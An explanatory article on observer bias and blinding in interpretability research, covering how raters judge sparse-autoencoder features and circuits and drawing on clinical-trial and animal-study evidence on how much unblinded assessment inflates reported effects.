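# Blinding human judges in interpretability evaluations

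## What does it mean to judge a feature or a circuit blind?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain what a trained neural network computes by breaking its internal activity into parts. Many of their results depend on human judgment. A researcher might look at examples that activate one part, decide whether they have anything in common, and name the part, sometimes also giving it a score. The researcher usually knows which method produced the part and which verdict would help the project.

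Medicine and the life sciences have long treated that kind of knowledge as a hazard. *Observer bias* is a systematic error in what a judge records, caused by what the judge expects or wants to see. *Blinding*, or masking, means withholding information that could sway a judge but is not needed for the judgement. In clinical trials with yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by an average of 36%, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a review by Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021). No study appears to have measured the same inflation directly in interpretability, so the case for blinding there rests on evidence from other fields and on what researchers do when they inspect a network.

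### What a rater looks at

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is that the network represents more properties than it has neurons and so spreads each property over many of them.

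A *feature* is a direction or unit inside a network that researchers propose as standing for one recognisable property of the input or output. To find features they often train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. If x is the list of neuron activities on one piece of text, the SAE approximates it as

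x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is a number giving how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises feature activity, so almost all the f's are zero on any given text. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most. A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE, but it approximates what a layer computes instead of reconstructing the layer's activity, which makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another.

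The equation doesn't give the meaning of feature number 2,041, so a rater opens a *feature dashboard*, a page showing texts or images that activate the feature, often with its effects on the output. The dashboard in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shows the text snippets with the strongest activation and others at lower levels, down to zero. It highlights the words where the feature is active and lists the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the feature makes more or less likely to come next.

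A *circuit* is a set of connected model parts that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues start from an "attribution graph", whose nodes include the features active on one prompt and whose arrows show how much each node contributes to the next. Even after an algorithm has removed the weak nodes, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. So the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes" and name each group according to their interpretation of the features' dashboards. The result is a short diagram, such as the chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

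### An ordinary inspection, step by step

Suppose a researcher has invented a new way to train SAEs and hopes it gives more interpretable features than the standard method. The researcher trains one SAE with each method and starts opening feature dashboards. Say one of them is for feature 2,041, from the new SAE.

The researcher does not choose feature 2,041 at random, because inspection tools let people sort features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents one such tool, SAEfarer, which has a table where users rank and filter features to find those worth a closer look. This is sensible for exploring a model, but by the time the researcher settles on 2,041, they know which SAE it came from and already have the impression that it looks promising. They have also closed several dashboards that looked like nonsense, perhaps too early. Bricken and colleagues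 mention features that made no sense at first but became understandable "with deeper inspection". A researcher who expects the new SAE to be good has a reason to keep looking at its features. If they spend ten minutes on each new feature and two on each old one, the new SAE will seem more interpretable even when both SAEs are equally good.

The texts that activate feature 2,041 most strongly are an airline's email about a late flight, a minister's statement after a scandal and a scene in a novel where someone begs forgiveness. Texts that activate it less strongly include a refund policy, a storm warning and the phrase "a sorry-looking sandwich". The researcher knows which result would be welcome and may be tempted to stop at the top of the list, which supports it. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning to anyone who views only the top examples.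 In their own ratings, they sampled examples evenly across the whole range of activation.

The researcher might now label the feature "apologies", though "customer complaints" or "the word *sorry* and its neighbours" would fit the top examples nearly as well. Ameisen and colleagues found how easily a plausible label can be wrong when they studied addition, where they could check each feature against every pair of numbers up to 99. From text examples alone, they had thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. If the researcher is writing a paper on politeness in language models, they will think of "apologies" first and may never consider the other labels.

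The researcher can find an excuse for each of the three texts. Companies do more or less apologise in refund policies, the storm warning expresses regret for the inconvenience, and the sandwich is a quirk of vocabulary. Each excuse is reasonable, but the researcher might well have counted the same texts against a feature from the old SAE. Real inspections involve similar decisions. In a circuit for recalling Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues kept in the "Michael Jordan" group a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. They disclosed this and gave their rule, which is that a mixed feature may stay if it shares a facet relevant to the prompt. That may be the right rule for tracing a single prompt, but whoever applies it knows what the circuit is meant to show.

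The researcher then rates the feature, say on a scale from 1 to 5. Feature 2,041 could be a 3 or a 4, and the researcher, who knows it came from the new SAE, gives it a 4. If four in ten of the new SAE's features are borderline and each gets the extra point, the SAE's average rating rises by 0.4 even though its features are the same.

Finally, the paper includes a figure of feature 2,041 and omits the dashboards that led nowhere. Some authors disclose this selection. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the cases they highlight are successes, and that these are "undoubtedly a biased sample". Without such a statement, a reader can't tell whether feature 2,041 is typical.

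A circuit leaves even more room for judgement, because the researcher also decides which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped features by the contexts that activate them, sometimes by their effect on the output and sometimes by their connections, "depending on the facet which is important for the claim we are making". They did not try to quantify how coherent the groups were, and left readers to check.

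### Whom to blind, and to what

Monaghan and colleagues identify as many as eleven groups that investigators might blind in a clinical trial, from patients to manuscript writers. Three roles matter most for interpretability, and in a small project one person may fill all three.

Blinding the rater, who looks at the dashboard and gives the verdict, means removing whatever reveals the item's origin. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), language-model judges saw the 15 strongest contexts for each feature under a code from F01 to F75, which hid the SAE's design and how often the feature was active. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models rated sets of four pictures without knowing which method had generated them. Removing the method's name is not always enough. Born (2024) points out in *Stop Fooling Yourself!*, a tutorial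 for neuroscientists, that a judge who knows that certain samples belong together may score them alike, even without knowing which group they are. When two SAEs are compared, their features therefore need individual codes and a shuffled order.

The analyst decides which ratings to exclude, how to average them and which comparison to run. Born's remedy is to label the groups "1" and "2" for the analyst and to reveal which is which only when the analysis is complete.

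The selector decides which features or prompts enter the study. In clinical trials, the safeguard for the corresponding step is allocation concealment, which is separate from blinding and keeps the people who enrol patients from knowing the next assignment. In interpretability, the simplest equivalent is to have a program draw features at random from each SAE before anyone opens a dashboard. Blinding the rater does not correct for biased selection. If the researcher picks the new SAE's features by hand and draws the old SAE's at random, a blind rater will correctly judge the new SAE's features in that sample to be better.

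What the judge does not know matters just as much. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated explanations of features without seeing an automated system's scores or each other's labels. This kept their ratings independent of the scores they were meant to validate. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of intervening on the model, so the results could not shape the labels, although the labellers knew the hypothesis. The blinded annotator in Bricken and colleagues' study was one of its authors, who presumably knew what the team hoped to find.

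Sometimes a judge needs the information that blinding would hide. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models that researchers trained to have a hidden quirk, and it describes its own SAE evaluation as "unblinded" because the judge, a language model, is told the quirk. The judge needs to be told because its task is to score whether feature descriptions are relevant to that quirk. A blind version would need a different task, such as having an investigator first guess the quirk from the features.

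The word "blind" alone is imprecise because it can describe many different arrangements. Monaghan and colleagues cite a survey in which clinical trialists gave 15 different working definitions of "double-blind". Under the current reporting guidelines for trials, trialists should drop the term and state who was blind, and to what.

### Errors that are not observer bias

Observer bias occurs when a judge's beliefs about an item change their verdict on it. Born describes a demonstration in which 157 veterinary students scored the social behaviour of pigs in two videos. Both videos were the same recording, with one mirrored and slightly altered in brightness, but the students believed that one showed pigs bred to be especially sociable. They recorded more friendly acts and fewer hostile ones for the supposedly sociable pigs.

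Other errors can also make a finding look better than it is, and they would survive a perfect blind.

One source of bias is the selection of good examples. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey of mechanistic interpretability, warns that cherry-picked results are not enough to show that researchers understand a neuron. Researchers can also select experimental settings that give good results. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their circuits by intervening on the model, they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Cherry-picking is hard to detect afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations of the form "the output would have been different if the input had been so", and concludes that cherry-picking can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation even under strong assumptions about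 transparency. Random sampling, or a selection rule fixed in advance, does more to prevent cherry-picking than blinding a rater does.

People also see patterns in noise. Even a careful reader with no stake in the matter may find a theme in 15 unrelated snippets. To address a related worry, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the resulting features were active on a single token, and they could not find interpretations that made much sense for the rest. This kind of comparison gives a baseline for how much apparent meaning arises without any learned structure. Null controls, which are items known to lack the property, serve the same purpose within a rating study. To guard against observer bias as well, the rater must not know which model a feature came from.

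Hiding the name of the method from a rater does not fix the last error, which lies in the measure. A rater may be blind, consistent and correct about the snippets on the page, and the feature may still not do what its label suggests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether features are active on newly written text that fits their description. Eight of the features it examined had automated interpretability scores above 0.9 out of 1 but a sensitivity of zero, meaning that they did not activate on the new text. The way the test passages began may explain the result for three of the eight, but not for the other five. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the broader point that information can be present in a network without the network using it, and that SAE features are not the only way to divide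 up a model's activity.

### When the risk is greatest

Observer bias has much more scope to affect a rater who decides whether 20 snippets "share a clear meaning" than one who counts how many contain Arabic script. Interpretability relies on the more subjective kind of judgement. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement, and two years later Ameisen and colleagues still relied "heavily on subjective evaluation". The medical evidence that subjectivity increases bias is mixed, however. Monaghan and colleagues report that some meta-analyses found stronger bias for subjective outcomes while others found no appreciable difference, perhaps because many outcomes that look objective, such as the reading of a heart trace, also involve interpretation.

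A judge's expectations determine the direction of the error. In another experiment that Born reviews, students rated the well-being of hens, and those with stronger prior opinions about organic and conventional farming showed a larger bias. A researcher who has spent months on a new SAE has a similar expectation before opening the first dashboard.

The researcher also stands to gain, since clean features make a better paper. Born suspects that such incentives worsen bias in real laboratories but knows of no systematic study of whether a stronger desire for a result produces a larger bias. The veterinary students favoured the sociable pigs even though they had no particular incentive to do so.

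## How much do verdicts change when the same cases are judged with and without blinding?

The veterinary students' scores for the pigs show that an expectation can change a judgement, but not how much it changes professionals' verdicts in real research. The most direct evidence on that comes from clinical trials in which two people assessed the same patients and only one of them knew which treatment each patient had received.

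### The paired design

Suppose surgeons test a new wound dressing against the standard one. After a month, the surgeon who applied the dressings examines every wound and records whether it has healed. A second surgeon, who does not know which patient got which dressing, examines the same wounds on the same day. The trial then gives two estimates of how well the new dressing works. Both come from the same patients, so differences in age, illness or quality of care can't explain a gap between them.

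Another approach is to compare treatment effects between trials that blinded their assessors and trials that did not. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, point out that double-blind trials may also be larger and better run, so a difference caused by trial quality could be mistaken for an effect of blinding. The paired design avoids this problem because blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. It also helps separate the effect of what the assessor knows from the effect of what the patient knows. If patients feel better because they know they got the new treatment, both assessors will hear about it, and the improvement will enter both estimates.

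Pairing works only if the two judgements are independent. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012), an earlier review of the same kind, excluded trials in which the assessors could see each other's results. It also excluded trials in which blinding had clearly failed, for instance because ceramic material on an X-ray revealed the experimental treatment. Finally, it left out expert committees that ruled on the unblinded clinicians' assessments, since such committees often know the clinicians' verdict or see only the cases the clinicians reported as events.

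### How to express the gap

For a yes-or-no outcome, each assessor's verdicts give an odds ratio. The odds of failure are the number of patients who did not improve divided by the number who did. Dividing the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group gives the odds ratio, and a value below 1 means that the treatment appears to help. The *ratio of odds ratios* (ROR) then compares the two assessors:

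ROR = unblinded odds ratio ÷ blinded odds ratio

An ROR below 1 means that the unblinded assessment made the treatment look better.

If the blinded assessor's verdicts give an odds ratio of 0.80 and the ROR is 0.64, the unblinded odds ratio is 0.80 × 0.64, or about 0.51. An odds ratio of 0.80 corresponds to about 44 failures per 100 treated patients, and 0.51 to about 34, if half of the control patients fail to improve. Researchers usually describe an ROR of 0.64 as a 36% exaggeration, because the unblinded odds ratio is 36% lower than the blinded one, but the apparent benefit can grow by much more than that. Here, the treatment cuts the odds of failure by 20% according to the blinded assessor and by 49% according to the unblinded one.

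Many outcomes are scores on a scale, such as the severity of a symptom. Because scales differ in length, researchers divide the difference between the average scores of the two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores spread. The result is a *standardised mean difference* (SMD). The gap between assessors is

difference in SMDs = unblinded SMD − blinded SMD

When lower scores mean better health, a negative difference means the unblinded assessor saw more benefit. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, a difference of −0.23 standard deviations is four to five points.

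### Yes-or-no outcomes

For the 2012 review, Hróbjartsson's team read 537 publications and found 25 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Only six had published usable figures for both groups of assessors. The team wrote to the investigators and searched US Food and Drug Administration files, which brought the number of trials with usable figures to 21, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, such as how severe a patient's angina was or whether a fracture had healed.

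The unblinded assessors' verdicts gave the more favourable odds ratio in 15 of the 21 trials. The pooled ROR was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the data are compatible with either a severe or a very small average distortion. The 36% figure that Monaghan and colleagues quote comes from this review. RORs in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded ones in both groups, 18% fewer among the controls and 35% fewer among patients who had received the experimental treatment. One might have expected assessors who hoped the treatment would work to record extra failures among the controls.

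Very few changed verdicts were enough to produce the bias. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Many of their disagreements must have cancelled out, because reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial was enough to remove the gap in treatment effects. In a hypothetical trial with 100 patients in each group, suppose a blinded assessor counts 20 failures among the controls and 17 among the treated, for an odds ratio of 0.82. If the unblinded assessor counts five of those 17 treated patients as successes, the odds ratio falls to 0.55, so changing five verdicts out of 200 produces a ratio of odds ratios (ROR) of 0.67.

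In the best-known real case, Noseworthy and colleagues' trial of multiple sclerosis treatments, plasma exchange had a significant effect according to the unblinded neurologists but not the blinded ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues caution that the discrepancy appeared for only one of the two experimental treatments and was not consistent over time. On the outcome they analysed, the trial's ROR was 0.81, and changing the verdicts on two of its 140 patients would have removed the gap.

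### Scales and waiting times

The 2013 review covers 16 trials with 2,854 patients and outcomes such as wrinkle severity, angina class and the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. The pooled difference between unblinded and blinded assessors' standardized mean differences was −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06). Blinded assessors found an average effect of −0.34, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by about 68% (14% to 230%). The percentage also depends on how well the treatment works. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculate that a bias of −0.23 would inflate a large true effect of −0.8 by 29% and a small one of −0.2 by 115%.

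The largest gap between blinded and unblinded scores was in a trial of a filler for facial wrinkles. Three investigators who scored photographs blind found a standardised mean difference (SMD) of −0.47 in favour of the new filler. The investigator who had given the injections scored the same patients in person and found an SMD of −1.57.

Some trials measure the time until an event, such as a relapse or the healing of a broken bone. They usually report a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in the two groups. Dividing the unblinded hazard ratio by the blinded one gives a ratio that can be read like an ROR. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014) found a pooled ratio of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) in seven trials that compared an experimental treatment with a standard control.

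That figure leaves out four trials in which the bias ran the other way. They compared a new oral form of a drug for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection, with the established intravenous form. The unblinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous control, with a ratio of 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82). Pooling all 11 trials gives 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12), which would suggest little or no bias. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) also keeps the "standard" and "atypical" trials separate.

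Separating trials after seeing the direction of their results is generally bad practice, but it is plausibly justified here because doctors may well have trusted the intravenous drug more than its oral substitute. If so, the retinitis trials are further evidence that expectations distort verdicts, and they show that the bias does not always favor the new treatment. The average bias across trials with opposite expectations can be near zero even if every assessor is biased.

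### Why a later pooled estimate is smaller

In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined within-trial comparisons from three earlier studies covering 83 trials. Their ROR of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) indicates much less exaggeration than the 2012 review's 0.64 and is far more precise. They considered the evidence moderately certain.

Two of the three studies are Hróbjartsson's reviews of yes-or-no and time-to-event outcomes. The third, *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* (Dello Russo, Cappoli and colleagues, 2021), compares how often the doctors running a trial and blinded central reviewers judged that cancer patients' tumours had responded to treatment. Across 33 comparisons from 20 phase 2 trials, the discrepancy index averaged 1.175 (1.083 to 1.264), meaning that the local doctors' response rates were about 17.5%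 higher than the central reviewers'.

The cancer trials almost certainly account for the smaller estimate. Inverted to match the direction of an ROR, their 1.175 becomes 0.85, nearly the same as the pooled result. In a standard meta-analysis, more precise studies get more weight. On the logarithmic scale, the cancer study's interval is about a fifth as wide as that of the 2012 review, which would give it roughly 27 times the weight. If the 0.73 estimate is the one that went into the pool, the cancer study would also have about ten times the weight of the time-to-event review, and would supply almost nine-tenths of the total weight.

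The 0.86 mostly describes how oncologists and central reviewers judge tumours, so it is not a correction of the 0.64 based on better data from the same kind of trial. The two figures may not even be in the same units, because a response rate describes one group of patients while an odds ratio compares two. Local doctors who overcounted responses equally in both groups would report high response rates without favouring either treatment. A ratio of rates also differs from a ratio of odds. If the blinded reviewers counted 30 responders in 100 patients and the local doctors counted 35, the rates would differ by a factor of about 1.17 but the odds by about 1.26. The cancer result is good evidence that unblinded doctors see more tumour response, but weaker evidence about how much bias this adds when treatments are compared.

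### When the two assessors see different things

The paired design holds the patients constant, but the assessors are usually different people and may not have the same information. A doctor who examines a face in person can see things that a colleague with a photograph can't, so some of the difference between their verdicts may come from the photograph rather than from blinding.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues split their 2013 results by how similar the two assessors and their procedures were. In ten trials the assessors used different procedures, such as a live examination and a video of one, and the difference in SMDs was −0.30 (−0.57 to −0.02). In the six trials where both used the same procedure, it was −0.09 (−0.24 to 0.06). The difference was −0.30 (−0.69 to 0.09) when the assessors were of different types and −0.13 (−0.27 to 0.01) when they were of the same type, for example both neurologists.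 The review concluded that these factors did not seem to influence the result, and the intervals do overlap. One trial was free of all five confounders the team had listed in advance, and its difference of −0.22 (−0.61 to 0.16) is close to the overall average but very imprecise. Still, in both comparisons the gap was smaller in the trials with more closely matched assessments, and those trials alone would not have established that a gap exists.

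If blinded assessors have poorer information, the results can look like observer bias even when nobody is biased. Suppose that 20 of 100 treated patients and 40 of 100 controls have failed to improve, and that an unblinded assessor who sees each patient in person gets every case right. The odds ratio is 0.375. A blinded assessor works from blurry photographs and gets one case in ten wrong, at random, in both groups. The blinded assessor counts about 26 failures among the treated patients and 42 among the controls, for an odds ratio of 0.49. The ROR is 0.77, even though the unblinded assessor made no mistakes. The unblinded assessor also records fewer failures in both groups, with a larger difference among the treated patients, which is the pattern that the 2012 review attributes to optimism.

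Random error is probably not the whole explanation, because it would make the assessors disagree about equally often in both groups. In the 2012 review, they disagreed on a median of 28% of treated patients and 16% of controls. Still, some of the 36% could come from what the blinded assessors could not see. Born similarly notes that in animal studies, when nobody knows the true answer, a gap between blinded and unblinded results does not show which is wrong, and in principle it could be the blinded one.

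### One experimenter and the same images

A small microscopy experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of blinding, because the same person made both the blinded and unblinded judgements. In *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, Dukkipati, Chihi and colleagues (2017) studied C-boutons, contact points where other nerve cells signal to the motor neurons of the spinal cord. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether C-boutons grow, shrink or stay the same size in mice with a mutation that causes a disease like amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS).

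The team gave an experimenter images of cells from 30-day-old mice without saying which mice had the mutation. The experimenter outlined each bouton at its largest cross-section, and software calculated the area. Bouton area did not differ significantly between the healthy and mutant mice. The experimenter later analysed the same slices again, along with others, this time knowing which mice had the mutation. The mutant mice's boutons then measured about 20% smaller, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0017). The experimenter did not know that the test was about blinding.

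A larger blinded comparison by the same laboratory gives some reason to think the blinded result was correct in this case. It used 80 to 110 cells per group and found no effect of the mutation on bouton size at any of four ages.

This experiment resembles feature inspection more closely than the rest of the paired evidence does. The experimenter looked at ambiguous images from two sources on a screen and made many small decisions, any of which could reasonably have gone either way. But the decisions were narrower, because the experimenter had to judge where a blurry edge lay, while a person reading a feature dashboard has to decide what a set of examples has in common and whether the exceptions matter.

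The result is also uncertain because one experimenter did both analyses, the blinded one first, and the unblinded one included images from additional slices. A significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other do not by themselves show that the conditions differ. The number of boutons measured also mattered. At 90 days, Dukkipati and colleagues found that the mutant mice had boutons 8% smaller when they measured about five per cell, but 16% larger when they measured two or three. Some of the apparent effect of unblinding could therefore be due to chance in which boutons the experimenter picked.

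The direction of the change is also puzzling. Most earlier papers that found a difference reported larger boutons in the mutant mice, but the unblinded experimenter found smaller ones, so a wish to confirm the majority of published results does not fully explain what influenced the outlines. Perhaps the experimenter expected diseased cells to look shrunken, or knowing there were two groups was enough to make small differences stand out.

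### Unusual trials and a misleading average

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may not be typical. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 trials from four leading medical journals in which some of the people involved knew the treatment and someone had to assess the outcome. Only 33 stated that the assessment was blinded; the rest either did not use blinded assessors or did not report it. Investigators who arrange both kinds of assessment may be unusually careful or have particular reason to worry about bias, so their unblinded assessors may not behave like those in ordinary trials.

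The three Hróbjartsson reviews are also not fully independent, because the 2012 and 2013 reviews drew on the same search, which ended in January 2010, and share some trials, including the one on multiple sclerosis. In the 2013 review, the evidence for bias is concentrated in a few conditions. The pooled difference was −0.56 (−0.90 to −0.23) in two trials of laser treatment for angina and −0.39, with a very wide interval, in three trials of wrinkle fillers. It was only −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.10) in nine trials on conditions other than angina, wrinkles and Parkinson's disease.

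In the 2013 review, the four trials whose publications focused on observer bias had a smaller average gap (−0.07) than the other 12 (−0.27). The data do not support the suspicion that researchers publish such comparisons mainly when the gap is large.

To find out which assessors are most at risk of bias, members of Hróbjartsson's team rated each trial for how subjective its outcome was and how involved the unblinded assessor was in the trial, a stand-in for wanting the treatment to succeed. They made these ratings blind, from copies of the trial reports with the comparisons between assessors blanked out. Trials with clearly subjective outcomes showed more bias than those with moderately subjective ones (ROR 0.55 against 0.93), but the relationship was not statistically significant. Involvement was not significantly associated with bias in either review. The reviews included only 21 and 16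 trials, so the team could easily have missed a real association.

The averages also mix assessors who had strong hopes for a treatment with others who had none. Hróbjartsson and colleagues add that some conscientious assessors may overcompensate and mark down the treatment they expect to favour. They infer that the bias among assessors with strong expectations is probably considerably larger than the average. In their 2012 review, they advise against using 0.64 to correct the result of an individual trial, because neither the size nor the direction of its bias is predictable.

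## Do unblinded studies report larger effects than blinded ones?

Most trials use either blinded or unblinded assessors, not both. If unblinded assessors tend to favour new treatments, trials with unblinded assessors should report larger benefits than similar trials with blinded ones. Researchers test this prediction with *meta-epidemiology*, the study of how study design relates to reported results. This method can draw on far more trials than the paired design, but its results are much less consistent.

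### How the comparison works

Researchers compare blinded with unblinded trials within individual meta-analyses, each of which combines trials of a similar treatment for the same condition. Comparing all blinded trials with all unblinded ones would not help much. Drug trials are easier to blind than psychotherapy trials, so a difference between the two groups might only mean that one kind of treatment works better than the other.

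Suppose a meta-analysis of a drug for depression contains six trials with blinded assessors and four without. The blinded trials give a combined odds ratio of 0.75 and the unblinded ones 0.60, so the ROR is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. In a second meta-analysis, on exercise after a stroke, the blinded trials give 0.80 and the unblinded ones 0.88, so the ROR is 1.10. Averaging the two RORs on the logarithmic scale with equal weight gives 0.94. A real study averages the RORs from dozens of meta-analyses and gives more weight to the precise ones. As in the paired trials, an ROR below 1 means that treatments looked better without blinding.

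The two odds ratios now come from different trials, so their ratio can reflect the differences in trial quality that the paired design rules out.

### The medical estimates conflict

In addition to their pooled paired estimate of 0.86, Pitre and colleagues combined 12 studies of assessor blinding, covering 119 meta-analyses and 1,579 trials, and found an ROR of 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). They rated the certainty of this figure as low, partly because few such studies adjust for other weaknesses of unblinded trials, such as poor allocation concealment, which can let investigators steer healthier patients towards the new treatment. Only one of the studies reported an adjusted estimate, an ROR of 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22).

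Poor allocation concealment probably doesn't explain the apparent effect of blinding, although comparing the two figures suggests that it does. The adjusted figure comes from 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, the same numbers as in MetaBLIND, which Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) published as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. MetaBLIND's ROR was already 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) before any adjustment, and adjusting for concealment moved it only to 1.04. So the two figures differ mainly because MetaBLIND's results differ from those of the other studies.

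MetaBLIND improved on the design of earlier studies, many of which had compared "double-blind" trials with all others and so couldn't show whose blinding mattered. Moustgaard's team, which included Hróbjartsson, screened 1,042 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence, and included 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. Two people independently coded whether the patients, healthcare providers and assessors in each trial were blind. When the publications were unclear, the team emailed investigators from the more recent trials. For the analysis of assessors, the team kept only outcomes that an observer had to judge and that trialists had measured in the hope of showing a benefit.

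Two members of the team, who did not know the trials' results, scored how subjective each outcome was. Heart rate scored low, superficial wound infection scored in the middle and the Hamilton depression scale scored high. The ROR rose with subjectivity, from 0.94 (0.71 to 1.21) to 1.05 (0.83 to 1.38) to 1.10 (0.75 to 1.63), whereas observer bias should make it fall. However, the intervals overlap so much that the trend means little. The highly subjective group, which matters most for interpretability, contained only eight meta-analyses with 77 trials, and its interval is compatible with unblinded assessors having exaggerated odds ratios by a quarter.

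Moustgaard and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them. They could not tell whether blinding matters less than people believe, whether the between-trial method is unreliable, or whether their estimates were too imprecise. They recommended that trialists keep blinding where they can, at least until someone replicates the study.

The *BMJ* published MetaBLIND with a linked editorial titled "Blindsided: challenging the dogma of masking in clinical trials". A blogger disputed the data behind one of MetaBLIND's other analyses, on whether blinding patients changes the symptoms they report. In a post quoted in *Bias due to a lack of blinding*, a discussion on a patient forum, the blogger described obtaining the dataset and finding trials wrongly labelled as blinded. The blogger also considered most of the trials too different for a meaningful comparison.

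That criticism does not directly concern assessors, but the team used the same rules to classify assessors as blind or not, and those rules relied heavily on inference. If a placebo-controlled drug trial was described as double-blind, the team counted everyone in it as blind unless the report indicated otherwise. If the report mentioned neither blinding nor a placebo, they counted nobody as blind. They had planned to repeat the analysis using only trials with definite information about blinding, but too few meta-analyses qualified.

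An earlier synthesis by Page and colleagues also found no average effect of assessor blinding, with an ROR of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) across four between-trial studies. Those studies mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, for which blinding should hardly matter. For subjective outcomes alone, they report a large effect, but those figures come from Hróbjartsson's paired reviews. The two results therefore differ in both outcome type and study design, and comparing them can't show which explains the difference.

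Clearer evidence that subjectivity matters comes from BRANDO, a combined analysis of seven earlier meta-epidemiological studies, which Page and colleagues included. In BRANDO, trials without double-blinding had an ROR of 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93) for subjective outcomes and 1.07 (0.78 to 1.48) for deaths. Adjusting for allocation concealment and the quality of randomisation barely changed the ROR for subjective outcomes, from 0.78 to 0.77. However, double-blinding usually covers patients too, so some of the effect may come from their own expectations. MetaBLIND compared double-blind trials with others on observer-reported subjective outcomes and found an ROR of 1.11 (0.86 to 1.44).

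A study of dental trials, *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, 2018), found that effects were 0.19 standard deviations larger (0.06 to 0.32) in trials that did not blind both patients and assessors. But according to Moustgaard and colleagues, the same study found no evidence that blinding assessors alone made a difference.

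Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) later surveyed 41 studies in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. Of these, 34 compared different trials and seven made the comparison within trials. They reported that unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes overestimated effects, with an ROR of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93), and rated the certainty as high. The survey summarises existing studies, so it does not replicate MetaBLIND, and it does not explain why MetaBLIND found no such overestimation.

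### Animals, ants and evolutionary biology

Animal experiments may avoid some of these problems, because the subjects do not know what the researcher hopes to find. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* (Hirst, Howick and colleagues, 2014) combined 28 systematic reviews that reported results with and without blinded assessment, covering about 120,000 animals. Most of the reviews were of stroke treatments. On average, blinding made almost no difference, at −0.01 standard deviations (−0.04 to 0.03), where a negative number means smaller effects in the blinded studies.

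The average combines outcomes with different results. For neurobehavioural scores, in which someone watches an animal and grades how well it moves or responds, blinded studies found effects 0.06 standard deviations smaller (0.02 to 0.10). For the volume of brain tissue killed by a stroke, which leaves less to the observer's judgement, blinded studies found effects 0.03 larger, a difference compatible with zero. Hirst and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The 0.06 difference is also very small, about a quarter of the 0.23 that Hróbjartsson's team found in paired trials with measurement scales.

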